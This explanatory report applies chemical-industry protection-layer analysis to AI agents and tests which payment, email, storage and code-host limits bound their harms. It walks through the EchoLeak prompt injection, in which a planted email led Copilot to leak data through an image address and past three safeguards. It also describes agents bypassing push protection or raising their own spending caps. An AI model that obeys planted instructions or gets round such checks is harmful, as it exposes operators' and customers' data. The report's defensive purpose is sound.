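# High-consequence AI agent actions that outside service limits do not cover

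## Service limits and independent protection layers

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes actions through software tools as well as producing text. The person or organisation that deploys the agent, called its operator, decides which accounts and permissions it gets. Suppose a small food company gives its agent access to the office mailbox, a payment card, the code-hosting account that holds its ordering software, and the controller of the cold store where it keeps fish. The agent can now answer customers, buy packaging, repair the ordering page and set the cold store's temperature, mostly without anyone watching.

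As *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out, a user who notices an error in a chatbot's answer can discard it, and nothing outside the conversation has changed. By the time someone notices an agent's error, the agent may already have sent a message or transferred money. Many such actions are hard or impossible to reverse, and in a task with many steps, an early mistake also limits what anyone can correct later.

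Companies that run payment, email, cloud and code services limit what any account can do. A provider limit is a restriction that an outside company enforces on its own servers, such as a spending cap on a card, a daily email quota or a lock against deletion. It binds an agent because the agent uses the account. When the food company's agent tries to buy packaging, it only produces a request. The software around the model passes that request to the seller and on to the card issuer, whose server adds the amount to what the card has already spent, compares the total with the cap, and approves or declines the purchase. The agent takes no part in the comparison, so including an explanation of why the purchase was urgent would not change the result.

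Much of the appeal of service limits is that persuasion does not affect them, whereas people can talk agents into things. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), an automated framework for testing agents, examines nine failures in which someone induced an agent to misbehave. The main factor was pressure from the attacker in five and poor reasoning about who had authority to give orders in the other four. Nine cases are few, but they show a kind of failure that cannot happen to a running total on a card issuer's server. The total is also on a machine that neither the agent nor the operator runs, so a bug in the operator's software or a careless instruction to the agent does not change it.

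A service limit is outside the agent's control only while the agent's login cannot change it. If the same credentials open the settings page where the company raises the cap, the agent can raise it too.

The food company might conclude that the limits on several of its accounts cap the damage its agent can do. Chemical engineers have a method for checking this kind of conclusion.

### How layer of protection analysis works

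Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) estimates how often an accident will happen from the frequency of its cause and the failure probabilities of the safeguards. Chemical companies developed it separately during the 1990s. According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, participants at a 1997 conference of its Center for Chemical Process Safety agreed that the method should be written down, and the Center published the first textbook in 2001. In *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), two of whom were principal authors of that textbook, guess that engineers have carried out several million such analyses. They describe the result as an order-of-magnitude approximation, good enough to show whether a plant needs another safeguard.

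The analyst begins by choosing a scenario, which pairs one cause with one harmful outcome. AIChE's *LOPA* stresses that the method takes these pairs one at a time. For the food company, one scenario is that a stranger's email contains a hidden instruction and the agent sends the stranger the customer list. Another is that the agent attaches the list to a genuine reply by mistake. The outcome is the same, but the analyst treats them separately because a filter that looks for hidden instructions might stop the first leak and would not stop the second.

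The analyst next estimates how often the cause occurs. For human error, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, British guidance that followed the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, multiplies the number of times a year that somebody performs a task by the chance of error each time. A weekly task with an error probability of 0.01 gives 52 × 0.01, or 0.52 errors a year. The same calculation would work for an agent. If it sent 10,000 emails a year and attached the wrong file once in 10,000 (both figures are invented), the cause would occur about once a year. *Cyber LOPA* (2020) extends the method to cyber attacks by treating an attack as another initiating event, alongside equipment failure and human error, with a rate that the analyst takes from field data. But an attacker who can choose the moment and try again after each refusal does not have a steady rate, so any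 such figure is less trustworthy than the failure rate of a pump.

The analyst then lists the safeguards, keeps only those that qualify as independent protection layers, and assigns each a probability of failure on demand. This is the chance that the safeguard fails when it is needed, where 1 means no protection. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) describes how to measure this probability, which comes from IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. The tester puts the safeguard through many independent demands and calculates the proportion it fails. The result therefore applies to the mix of demands in the test. A content filter that catches 99 of 100 ordinary leaks may catch far fewer leaks designed to get past it.

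The last step is multiplication. Jahanian (2025), in *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions*, gives the rule for a single cause:

outcome frequency = cause frequency × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the probability of failure on demand of one layer. The outcome happens only if the cause occurs and every layer then fails, which is why the terms multiply. Typical values appear in *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA)*, a training course by the engineering firm Kenexis. A slip in a task with a daily opportunity for error happens about once a year; a person's response to an alarm fails one time in ten; a spring-loaded relief valve, which opens by itself when pressure gets too high, fails one time in a hundred. If a plant has both safeguards, and somebody other than the person who slipped answers the alarm, the accident frequency is:

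1 event a year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year

or about once in a thousand years. A safeguard with a failure probability of 1 changes nothing in this sum, however much it cost and however well it works on other days.

The product rule is valid only if the layers fail independently of one another and of the cause. When they do not, Jahanian directs analysts to use fault tree analysis, which traces an accident back through combinations of basic failures. Bridges and colleagues are equally strict about independence.

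### Which safeguards qualify

Most of the work lies in deciding what to leave out. Bridges and Casarez (2020), in *LOPA in Action*, print a worksheet for a drum that feeds a reactor. The cause is a false signal that stops the feed pumps, about once in ten years, after which hot liquid at 1,200 pounds per square inch can flow backwards and burst the drum. The plant has several things that an optimist might count:

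| Safeguard | Probability of failure on demand | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary control system | No credit | It opens a valve in the wrong direction for this accident |
| Human intervention | No credit | The drum can burst within seconds |
| Two check valves in the main line | No credit | Nobody inspects or tests them |
| Automatic shut-off valve | 0.1 | It closes to prevent the reverse flow |
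| Pair of relief valves | 0.001 | No valve in the relief path can block them |

The two remaining protection layers bring the frequency to 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.001 per year, or once in 100,000 years. However good the control system and the staff may be, in this scenario the control system acts the wrong way and the staff act too late.

A safeguard must pass three textbook tests to count as an independent protection layer. It must be effective, meaning that it prevents the outcome when it works as designed; independent of the cause and of every other layer; and auditable, so that somebody can check that it still works. Under the fuel-storage guidance, an effective layer needs a means of detecting the danger, deciding what to do, and acting in time, so an alarm alone is only part of a layer. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), on the protection systems of the Large Hadron Collider, likewise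 states that reliable and independent protection is useful only if it acts before the consequence becomes irreversible. By this standard, a spending cap is a complete layer because the issuer's server adds up the charges, compares the total with the cap, and declines an excess payment before the money moves. A warning that the mail provider sends an hour after a suspicious message is not a complete layer.

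The independence requirement rules out many apparent safeguards. If a worker's error is the cause, the analyst cannot count on the same worker to catch it. Bridges and colleagues extend this rule to the worker's whole team, which may appear only once in a scenario. A provider limit easily meets the requirement, but an instruction telling an agent to double-check its own emails does not when the agent's own error is the cause.

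For auditing, Bridges and Casarez require a plant that claims a failure probability of 0.1 for a human response to keep records of drills in which people performed the action correctly and fast enough 90% of the time; for a claim of 0.01, the figure is 99%. A later book from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (2015) expands the tests into seven "core attributes": independence, functionality, integrity, reliability, auditability, access security and management of change. *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA*, a 2018 note from the consultancy Primatech, explains the last two. Access security means preventing unauthorized changes to the safeguard, whether by hand or by cyber attack. Management of change means reviewing, approving and recording every alteration before it takes effect.

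These two additions apply directly to provider limits, and an example from Bridges and colleagues shows how much they can matter. Several companies found that their relief valves failed with a probability between 0.001 and 0.02. They also found a probability between 0.01 and 0.04 that somebody had left the isolation valve next to the relief valve closed, which disables the relief valve, even though a tag certified that it was open. The 2015 book allows a plant with this arrangement to claim a failure probability no lower than 0.1 until it has audited the error or installed something more dependable. Similarly, a card cap can be a mediocre layer even if the issuer's arithmetic is flawless, because its failure probability includes the chance that an employee never set it, or raised it for one large order and forgot to lower it again.

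A safeguard that passes the tests qualifies as a protection layer only for a specific scenario, as Primatech explicitly says. The fuel depot's bund, for example, is a wall around a storage tank that holds spilled liquid. It can keep petrol out of the groundwater, but it does not stop a cloud of petrol vapour from forming above the spill and exploding. It can therefore count as a protection layer against groundwater contamination but not against a vapour explosion.

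It is somewhat uncertain how far this approach applies to AI agents. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) acknowledges that agents differ greatly from chemical plants and aircraft in physical form and regulation, and uses the older fields as a source of concepts. Proposals for agents already use the same logic. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls for several independent controls, including human review of irreversible actions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) applies the product rule to unlawful acts by AI systems but warns that correlated failures reduce the benefit. The tests seem to transfer better than the failure probabilities. Bridges and colleagues complain that even chemical plants, which have decades of records, copy these probabilities from a handbook without checking them against their own equipment, and operators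 of agents have much shorter records.

### What a limit counts

A provider limit therefore usually does well on independence, and an operator can often audit it by attempting an action just over the limit. The remaining criterion, effectiveness, depends on what the limit counts.

The provider guarantees only that the counted quantity will not exceed the cap. If the harm rises with that quantity, the cap also limits the harm. Card spending is the clearest case, since the loss and the counted quantity are both money. A $500 cap limits the loss but does not prevent it, because the agent can still waste $499. The cap is therefore a protection layer only for the scenario "the agent loses more than $500". Bridges and colleagues report that analysts often define the consequence too loosely, so that the safeguard does not match the accident. A vague phrase like "the agent misuses the card" would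 make that mistake likely.

A quota does not help when a single action does all the harm, such as one email that sends the customer list to a competitor. Any quota that leaves the mailbox usable allows at least one email, so its probability of failure on demand is 1 for this scenario. Lowering the quota Q does not help until it reaches zero, which stops all the company's outgoing mail. Limits on data requests can fall in between. If a service returns one customer record per request, a cap on requests slows down a thief who wants all of them, but the cap does not help if a single request can return the whole file.

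So a cap protects only where the quantity it counts rises with the harm. For AI agents this yields a claim that real services and incidents can bear out or refute: limits on money, requests and deletions should hold back overspending, floods of traffic and mass erasure, and should rarely hold back a harm that one permitted act completes. Four kinds of harm look likely to be of that sort:

- **Disclosure.** Confidential data leaves the company, and a single message or web request can carry enough of it to do the damage.
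- **Messages and posts.** The agent sends or publishes something false, abusive or threatening about an outsider, and the injury depends more on what the text contains and who reads it than on how many texts there are.
- **Legal commitments.** The agent makes a promise or accepts a contract that binds the company, perhaps for a sum that never passes through the capped card.
- **Physical changes.** The agent alters the state of a machine or a building, as when one new temperature setting for the cold store spoils everything in it.

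## What payment, email, cloud and code services cap

The food company's agent already has a card, a mailbox and a code-hosting account. Suppose the company also keeps its backups with a cloud storage service. All four providers publish their limits, so anyone can check the claim about single acts against the current figures.

### Card spending

Businesses use Issuing, a service from the payments company Stripe, to create cards for their staff or software. Stripe's *Issuing spending controls* describes two default limits. Spending on a new card is limited to $500 a day if nobody has set a limit, and no card can be used for more than $10,000 in one authorization, the approval request a seller sends for each purchase. Stripe's support staff can remove either limit at the customer's request. Customers can also set their own limits, for instance per authorization, week or month, and the stricter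 limit applies where two overlap. Stripe declines purchases that would exceed a limit.

A $500 daily cap is good protection against losing $50,000, but an agent can still spend more than $500. The total resets at midnight UTC, so the agent could spend $500 at one minute to midnight and another $500 two minutes later. Stripe warns that a purchase may take up to 30 seconds to count toward the total. In the worst case, ten purchases of $400 within that gap would each pass as the first of the day and together cost $4,000. Tips and fees that a seller adds afterwards can also push spending over the limit.

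A customer may also remove the default by accident. Stripe says the $500 daily default applies to cards on which nobody has set a spending limit, but a spending limit can cover just one category of seller. A company that sets only a $40 weekly limit on fast food may therefore lose the default, and its agent could then buy electronics for up to $10,000 at a time. Stripe advises customers to list the permitted or forbidden categories as well. Defaults also differ between products. Stripe Treasury's default for American cards is $30,000 per transaction and per day, sixty times the daily default for Issuing.

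Careful settings fix most of this, and card controls limit overspending. They restrict payments by amount, the seller's line of business and the seller's country. They don't check what the agent promised the seller, and a debt under a contract doesn't have to be paid through the card.

### Email quotas

Google allows a paid account on Workspace, its office suite for organisations, to send 2,000 messages in any 24 hours. It also limits recipients to 10,000 a day, of whom no more than 3,000 may be outside the organisation. A user who exceeds a limit cannot send new mail for up to 24 hours, but can still receive mail.

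Now suppose the agent attaches a file of 10,000 customer records to a single message. The share of the daily allowance that it uses is:

1 message ÷ 2,000 messages = 0.0005, or 0.05%

One outside address also uses only about 0.03% of the 3,000 outside recipients allowed. The size limit would not stop the message either. If each record takes up 200 bytes (an invented but ordinary figure), the file is 2 megabytes, and Google accepts 25 on most editions. A 25-megabyte file would hold 125,000 such records and still count as one message.

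The quota does limit how many strangers a runaway agent can email in a day, which is close to what Google designed it for. But it covers only email. Users on free trial accounts, which have lower limits, can still share Google Drive documents with outsiders after reaching their email limit, though the outsiders aren't notified.

Amazon Simple Email Service (SES), which programs use to send mail, counts recipients rather than messages. One email to ten people uses ten units of the quota, according to *Managing your Amazon SES sending limits* from Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. A new account starts at 200 recipients in 24 hours and one message a second. Once AWS has approved an account for ordinary use, the quota varies by customer, and AWS's *Increasing your Amazon SES sending quotas* says that AWS may raise it automatically if recipients want the account's mail.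 Counting recipients measures mass mailings more accurately than counting messages, but it does not help prevent an agent from sending a customer list to one competitor.

Quotas are also hard to tighten because honest customers run into them first. In 2024 Microsoft announced a limit of 2,000 outside recipients a day for each mailbox on Exchange Online, its hosted email service. Microsoft cancelled the plan in January 2026, in a notice now at the top of its *Exchange Online to introduce External Recipient Rate Limit* (2024). According to Petri's *Exchange Online Cancels External Recipient Limit Following Customer Feedback*, customers had complained of serious operational trouble, and the older limit of 10,000 recipients a day for each mailbox remains, as does a limit for the whole organisation.

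### Deletion locks

Cloud storage can also have time-based restrictions. Object Lock, a feature of Amazon's S3 file storage service, prevents anyone from deleting or overwriting a stored file until a set date, but the customer has to switch it on. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two modes. In compliance mode, nobody can delete the locked version of a file or shorten the lock, not even the root user, the login with full power over the account. The only way to remove the file early is to delete the whole AWS account. In governance mode, a user with a special permission can override the lock.

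If an agent tries to delete a particular version of a locked file, S3 returns an "access denied" error. If the request names only the file, S3 reports success and adds a delete marker. This is a soft delete, meaning the file looks deleted but the old version remains and someone can restore it. Without a lock, anyone with the right permission can also delete the old version by specifying it in the request.

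Object Lock's compliance mode is about as good as a provider limit gets at stopping an agent from erasing the backups. The agent can't use its login to weaken the lock, and an operator can test it by trying to delete a locked file. But Object Lock doesn't stop anyone from adding a new version of a file. The agent could add a corrupted price list as the newest version, and software that reads the current version would use the wrong prices until someone noticed. Object Lock also doesn't restrict reading, so an agent with permission to read the customer list can copy it out of a locked store and email it.

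Anyone with permission to set the lock's retention period can extend it, and in compliance mode nobody can shorten it again. An agent with that permission could therefore irreversibly lock personal data that the company has a duty to erase. AWS lets customers set a maximum retention period, which would limit how far an agent could extend the lock.

### Requests to a code host

GitHub stores software projects in repositories and lets programs work on them through an API, an interface for automated requests. According to GitHub's *Rate limits for the REST API*, a user can make 5,000 requests an hour, or 15,000 for some apps belonging to organisations on its Enterprise Cloud plan. GitHub also limits requests that create content, such as comments, generally to 80 a minute and 500 an hour. At either limit, GitHub returns an error and the program has to wait. If the program keeps sending requests,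 GitHub may ban it.

One defamatory comment uses 1/500 of the hourly content allowance. GitHub also sets a limit of 900 points a minute, in which most requests that read something count as one point and most that change something count as five. That allows 900 reads or 180 changes a minute, which protects GitHub's servers. But the points depend on the type of request, so a change that corrects a typo and one that breaks the food company's ordering page would normally each count as five.

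Request counts are also a poor measure of data volume. For large files, GitHub allows an authenticated user 3,000 requests a minute. Each request can cover 100 files by default, so the user can download 300,000 files a minute. One request could be enough to download the food company's entire collection of files.

### Restrictions on content and destination

The figures so far support the claim, but the same companies also offer restrictions based on where a message is going or what it contains, and some of these can stop a single harmful act.

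The simplest limit is the sandbox, the state in which an Amazon SES account starts. According to AWS's *Request production access (Moving out of the Amazon SES sandbox)*, a sandboxed account can send only to email addresses and domains that the customer has verified, or to a test mailbox. This works as a destination allowlist, a list of the only places an agent's messages may go. If the food company verified its own staff and six wholesalers, an agent sending through SES could not email the customer list to a stranger, even if a hidden instruction told it to. It could still send the list to the wrong wholesaler, or send offensive messages to all six. The sandbox also doesn't restrict the agent's Gmail account. AWS intends the sandbox for testing, so a company that wants to email ordinary customers has to leave it, and its account can then send to any recipient.

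GitHub's push protection checks the content of a push, which is an upload of changes to a repository, and blocks it if it detects a secret (a credential such as an access key). GitHub's *Keeping secrets out of public repositories* (2024) reports that the company detected more than a million leaked secrets in public repositories in the first eight weeks of that year. GitHub then turned the protection on by default for every push to a public repository. The protection is also on by default for AI tools that reach public repositories through GitHub's server for MCP, a standard for connecting language models to outside software. There it covers actions such as opening an issue, which is a post about a fault in the project.

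Push protection is an exception to the claim. One leaked key can open a whole database, and push protection often prevents such a leak, which no quota would. But it catches only text that matches a pattern. GitHub's *Supported secret scanning patterns* lists 478 patterns for the credentials of particular companies, plus general ones for secrets such as private keys and database connection strings. Customer names and addresses match none of these, and neither does a confidential plan in plain English, though an organisation can define extra patterns. To avoid false alarms, push protection recognises only the most recent versions of each company's tokens, so an old key that still works may get through.

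Data loss prevention (DLP) goes further, because the customer decides what counts as sensitive. In Google Workspace, an administrator writes a rule, such as one against sending credit card numbers. Gmail scans the text and attachments of outgoing messages, then blocks the message, quarantines it for an administrator to review, warns the sender, or only records the event. According to Google's *About DLP for Gmail*, Gmail scans mail from third-party email apps after it leaves the sender's mailbox but before it reaches the recipient. For these apps, Gmail treats a "warn" rule as a block, so an agent using one can't override the warning. In Gmail's web page, the warning has a "send anyway" button, which an agent operating a browser could click.

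A data loss prevention (DLP) rule that matched the food company's customer list would stop the leak that used 0.05% of the quota. It would miss the same list in a password-protected file, because the scan cannot read the contents, though a separate attachment rule can hold back all such files. It would probably also miss a summary that revealed the important facts without using the words or numbers the rule looks for. A "warn" rule does not stop calendar invitations, which Gmail sends by another path, so the company would need a "block" rule for them. A small company may not have DLP at all, because Google offers it on the Enterprise, Education and Frontline editions but not the Business editions.

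One option in Google's system covers more than disclosure. A rule doesn't need a condition, so an administrator can quarantine every outgoing message, including any that makes a false accusation or a rash promise. The company's protection then depends on a person who has to read every quarantined message.

Microsoft 365 has similar rules under the name Purview, but checking messages before they leave Outlook requires an E5 subscription. The example rule in Microsoft's *Get started with oversharing pop ups* blocks any email labelled "highly confidential" unless the recipient is at one named domain, and no user can override it. This is a basic form of information-flow control, which labels data and blocks any action that would send it where its label forbids. Microsoft's *Prevent external sharing of sensitive data in Exchange Online* likewise recommends naming the recipients who may receive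 sensitive information. A label-based rule can stop a paraphrase that a pattern would miss, provided that the message still has its label. If nobody labelled the customer list, or the agent copied it into a new message without a label, the rule does not block the message. Encrypted attachments are a gap here too, because Microsoft says the scan in the new version of Outlook cannot read them.

Some of Microsoft's newer rules restrict what an AI system may read. Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) describes a setting, announced that summer, that stops Microsoft's assistant Copilot from using email from outside domains in its answers. Earlier settings could keep Copilot away from files with certain labels and stop it from searching the web. With the new setting on, Copilot would not draw on a stranger's email that contains a hidden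 instruction. The setting does not prevent a wrong file from being attached to a genuine reply. It also applies only to Copilot, and an assistant that answers customers can hardly ignore their messages.

The last candidate is Gmail's undo button. Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages* describes a cancellation period of 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds, during which the sender can click "Undo". After that, the University of Michigan tells its staff and students, nobody can recall the message. A person who notices a wrong attachment can use those seconds, but nobody is watching the screen when an agent works unattended. The button is also part of Gmail's interface, which a program that sends mail by API doesn't use. In layer of protection analysis terms, the undo period provides a way to act on a danger but no way to detect it, and 30 seconds gives a person very little time to notice one.

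### Who can change the rule

Google sets the Gmail quota and GitHub sets its request limits, and no login at the food company can change them. Card limits, Object Lock and DLP rules also run on the providers' servers, but the customer sets them, so they count as independent protection only if the agent's credentials cannot change them.

An agent can raise its own Stripe spending limit if the company gives it the account's secret key, perhaps so that it can create cards. Stripe lets customers set and update spending controls through its API with that key, so raising the limit takes the agent one more request. An agent that has only the card details cannot change the limit.

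In S3, an agent can remove a governance-mode lock only if it has the bypass permission. An agent with that permission might remove the lock by accident, because Amazon's web console adds the override instruction to delete requests by default. AWS also has a legal hold, a lock with no end date, but any user with permission to place a hold can lift it. Only compliance mode stays in force whatever permissions the agent has, unless it can delete the account.

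An agent that only sends mail doesn't need an administrator's login, so it usually can't change DLP rules. But it may be able to override them. Microsoft's *Configure policy tips for DLP policies* describes a setting that customers can turn on to let users bypass a block by entering a business justification or reporting a false alarm. The system records the reason they give. Having to write a reason may make an employee stop and think, but a language model can produce a plausible one immediately. The company should therefore turn off overrides for an agent's mailbox.

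Push protection has the same weakness, although GitHub imposes it. GitHub's *What is push protection?* says that by default anyone with write access to a protected repository can bypass the block by choosing a reason, such as "I'll fix it later". GitHub's *Working with push protection from the REST API* explains that a program whose request is blocked receives an error and can then remove the secret or call another endpoint to create a bypass. An agent trying to finish a task can therefore create the bypass with one more request. GitHub's *Secret scanning push protection is supported for content upload REST API endpoints* (2024) adds that this request must come from the same individual or application that GitHub blocked. Under the default protection for individual users, GitHub sends no alert about a bypass unless the repository has its own push protection switched on.

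An organisation can close this gap with the setting described in GitHub's *Delegated bypass for push protection*, which sends bypass requests from ordinary contributors to a reviewer and lets them expire after seven days. Organisation owners and security managers can still bypass the block, so the setting only constrains an agent that has neither role. GitHub also suggests exempting trusted automation, such as service accounts that push often, from the check. An administrator could easily include an AI agent in that group, and push protection would then not catch the agent's mistakes.

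The SES sandbox falls between the two. AWS imposes it, and the customer can ask to leave it with a short form or a single command, which an agent with broad permissions could send. The agent cannot lift the restriction alone, because AWS staff review the request. But the reviewers are looking for spammers and have no way to know that the food company was relying on the sandbox to contain its agent.

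A weakness of provider-imposed limits is that the provider can change them. Google and GitHub both reserve the right to alter some limits without notice. Microsoft's *Updates to Tenant External Recipient Rate Limit (TERRL) Quotas* (2026), a notice last updated in late September, cuts the allowance for trial organisations to 500 outside recipients a day. Changes can also loosen a limit, as when an SES quota increases automatically. The food company cannot apply management of change to a provider's quota, so it can only check the current figure regularly.

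The claim therefore needs narrowing. No numerical limit on these services stops a harm that a single permitted action completes. Restrictions on content and destination can stop some disclosures, but the broad ones exist only where the customer has set them up. The closest safeguard against a false accusation or a binding promise in an email is a quarantine on all outgoing mail. None of the four services governs the temperature of the cold store.

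| Service | Counted or checked quantity | Harm bounded | Harm left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe Issuing card | Dollars: by default $500 a day and $10,000 per authorization | Overspending on the card | Debts that never pass through the card |
| Google Workspace mailbox | 2,000 messages and 3,000 outside recipients in 24 hours | Spam and mass harassment | One email that leaks data, defames someone or makes a promise |
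| Amazon SES sandbox | 200 recipients in 24 hours, all verified | Floods of mail and any message to a stranger | A harmful message to a verified recipient |
| Amazon SES after approval | Recipients in 24 hours; the figure varies by account | Floods of mail | Any single harmful email |
| Amazon S3 Object Lock | Time left on the lock of each file version | Erasure and overwriting | Copying the file; a bad new version on top |
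| GitHub API | 5,000 requests and about 500 new items of content an hour | Floods of traffic and posts | One defamatory post or one damaging code change |
| GitHub push protection | Credentials that match a known pattern | Leaked access keys, unless the agent bypasses the block | Customer records and confidential prose |
| DLP in Gmail and Microsoft 365 | Content, labels and recipients named in the customer's rule | Disclosures that the rule describes | Encrypted files, missing labels and content that nobody foresaw |
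| Gmail undo | 5 to 30 seconds after sending | A mistake that a person spots at once | Anything that an unattended agent sends |

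## Confidential data sent out in one permitted request: the EchoLeak flaw

A limit on the number of requests should help least against disclosure, because a single request can carry a whole customer list. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows this. Thousands of companies use Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs. An outsider who sent one email to an employee could make Copilot pass the company's confidential data to the outsider's server in an ordinary web request.

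### Discovery and repair

According to Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, researchers at the security company Aim Security took about three months to work out how Copilot works internally. They found the flaw in January 2025 and told Microsoft privately. Microsoft tried to fix it in April and found more problems in May. Aim waited until the fix was complete and published its findings on 11 June. Its co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman that five months was a very long time for such a fix, and that it took so long partly because Microsoft had to bring in the right teams and explain a new kind of flaw to them. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

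The flaw's public reference number is CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10 ("critical"), and the American standards institute NIST scored it at 7.5 ("high"), according to GCVE (2025), an online catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Microsoft's score was higher mainly because it judged that the damage could spread beyond the faulty component. Both rated the effect on confidentiality as high and on availability as none, meaning that an attacker could copy the data but couldn't erase it or lock anyone out.

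Nobody seems to have been harmed. Microsoft said in its advisory, as reported in SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, that no one had exploited the flaw in the wild, and Aim knew of no affected customer. Outsiders can't check this because the relevant logs belong to Microsoft. EchoLeak is therefore evidence of what one request could do in a working product, but not of how often such leaks happen. The Microsoft Security Response Center's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* covers a later flaw of the same type.

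### How the data left

When an employee asks Copilot a question, it first searches their mailbox, files and chats for relevant passages, then gives these to a language model along with the question. Some of the passages may come from a stranger's email.

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' account of the flaw. The attack was an indirect prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that an AI system will read. The attacker's email contained instructions that Microsoft's filter for planted instructions failed to recognise. When an employee's question brought up that email, the model followed the instructions. It picked out the most sensitive information in the material before it and wrote it into the web address of an image. The employee's browser then tried to load the image, as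 browsers do on any page, and so sent out the address with the data inside it.

Aim called the attack "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to click on anything, but they did have to ask Copilot something that led it to retrieve the email. The attack could leak anything in Copilot's context at that moment, including the chat so far and any files it had retrieved. Copilot can read only what the employee can read, so less could leak if the employee had access to few files.

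Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about these attacks, describes EchoLeak as an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products. In his account, such attacks require a system that can read private data, reads text an attacker can write, and has some way to send data out. A company can prevent them by removing any one of these conditions. Copilot's newer setting against outside email removes the attacker's text. If an assistant has to read customers' email, the company has to stop it from sending data out instead.

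### Why the usual limits would not have acted

Suppose the food company had used Copilot in early 2025 and set every limit its card, mail, storage and code services offer. The attack would have consisted of one incoming email, one question from an employee and one request for an image.

A card spending limit wouldn't have stopped the leak, because nobody bought anything. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) points out that Copilot couldn't send email by itself and that the data left when the browser loaded an image. An email quota would therefore have had nothing to count, and a data-loss-prevention rule on outgoing mail would have had no message to scan. A cap on web requests would have allowed the request for one image, because it has to allow ordinary browsing. A deletion lock would have protected the original file but not stopped a copy from leaving. In this scenario, each of these limits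 has a probability of failure on demand of 1.

If a web address can be 2,000 characters long (an assumed figure), one request can carry 100 passwords of 20 characters each. A limit on the length of addresses would be more closely tied to the harm than a limit on the number of requests, but even a 20-character limit would let one password through.

Reddy and Gujral recommend rate limits, but only to detect unusual traffic and temporarily lock the system. That could cut short a long series of leaks, but it would not prevent the first one.

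Besides the filter for planted instructions, Microsoft had Copilot remove outside links from its answers and restrict where images could come from. The researchers studied each of these three safeguards until they found a way past it, then combined the results in a single email. An attacker who works this way may need a few months to get past all three, so multiplying their failure rates is a poor way to estimate the risk. For example, assuming that each fails independently one time in ten gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one success in a thousand attacks.

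### Why a disclosure cannot be undone

Once the request arrived, the attacker's server log held a copy of the data. The employee could then delete the email, Microsoft could delete Copilot's answer, and the company could revoke Copilot's access to all company files or even delete its own copy of the data, but none of these steps would remove the copy in the log. Revoking access would only prevent Copilot from reading the files again.

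A company cannot make leaked data secret again, even though it can restore erased data from a backup. *PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts sending data among the effects that nobody can undo once the action has run. A court might order the recipient to delete the data, but the company could not confirm that no other copy existed.

How much this matters depends on the data. The food company can replace a leaked password within minutes, making the old one useless, but it has no similar fix for its customers' leaked home addresses.

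A protection layer against disclosure therefore has to act before the request leaves. An alarm afterwards may prevent a second leak or give the company time to change its passwords, but it can't undo the first. EchoLeak also left little to trigger an alarm. Reddy and Gujral note that the employee would have seen, at most, what looked like a broken image, and that the attacker could have Copilot leave the email out of its list of sources.

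### Destination allowlists

A destination allowlist should block requests to the attacker's server, whatever address the model writes, but something other than the model has to enforce the list.

In Copilot's case, the employee's browser enforced the limit. Microsoft's web page came with a content security policy, a set of rules listing the domains from which the page may load material. Before loading an image, the browser checks the domain in the image's address against the list and sends nothing if there is no match. When Aim's researchers tried the attacker's own domain, the policy blocked it.

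A browser's list covers only what the browser loads. For an agent that runs programs on a server, the operator can enforce the list at an outbound proxy, a machine that all traffic from the agent's server must pass through. For email, the mail provider can enforce it, as Amazon does for accounts in its SES sandbox. If the list is just a file on the agent's own machine, an agent that can edit the file can add to it.

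The allowlist failed in EchoLeak because it checked only which domain received the request, not what that domain did next. Microsoft's list had more than two dozen entries, several of which covered every site under a domain. One of the permitted Microsoft services would fetch an outside address on request. With every part working as designed, the browser sent its request to this service, which passed the data on to the attacker.

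Shared platforms create the same problem without any relay. If the food company allows a file-sharing site because it keeps its recipes there, a thief can open an account on the same site. Both accounts use the same domain, so a list of allowed domains can't block one without blocking the other.

Reddy and Gujral recommend a stricter version, in which the operator lists only the sites that the application needs, with no entries that cover whole families of sites. The operator would also send permitted requests through its own proxy, check where redirects lead, and strip extra text from addresses, because that text carries the data out. They expect such strict lists to stop an attack like EchoLeak, but they based their ratings on reasoning about the published attack and didn't reproduce it or test any defence.

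So a short list of allowed sites, with no relay or shared platform on it, could be a real protection layer against leaks to strangers. Its probability of failure on demand is mostly the chance that somebody has listed a site that passes data on. An operator can audit for that, but the audit may go out of date even if the list stays the same, because the owner of a listed site can add a feature that fetches outside addresses.

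### Information-flow control

An allowlist treats every message to a listed address the same way. Information-flow control, which computer scientists have studied since the 1970s, also takes into account where the message's contents came from. Microsoft's rule for labelled email is a basic form of it.

Two papers from Microsoft describe how this works for agents. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents a system called FIDES. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents PRUDENTIA, a successor built on FIDES. Each piece of data gets a label with two parts. The integrity part is "trusted" or "untrusted", depending on whether an attacker could have written the data. The confidentiality part can be "public" or "secret", but a more useful version lists the people who may read the data.

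New text needs a label too. A language model mixes everything it has read, and the system can't see which inputs affected a given sentence. It therefore assumes that all of them did. If text z comes from x and y, its label is the "join" of theirs, written

label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

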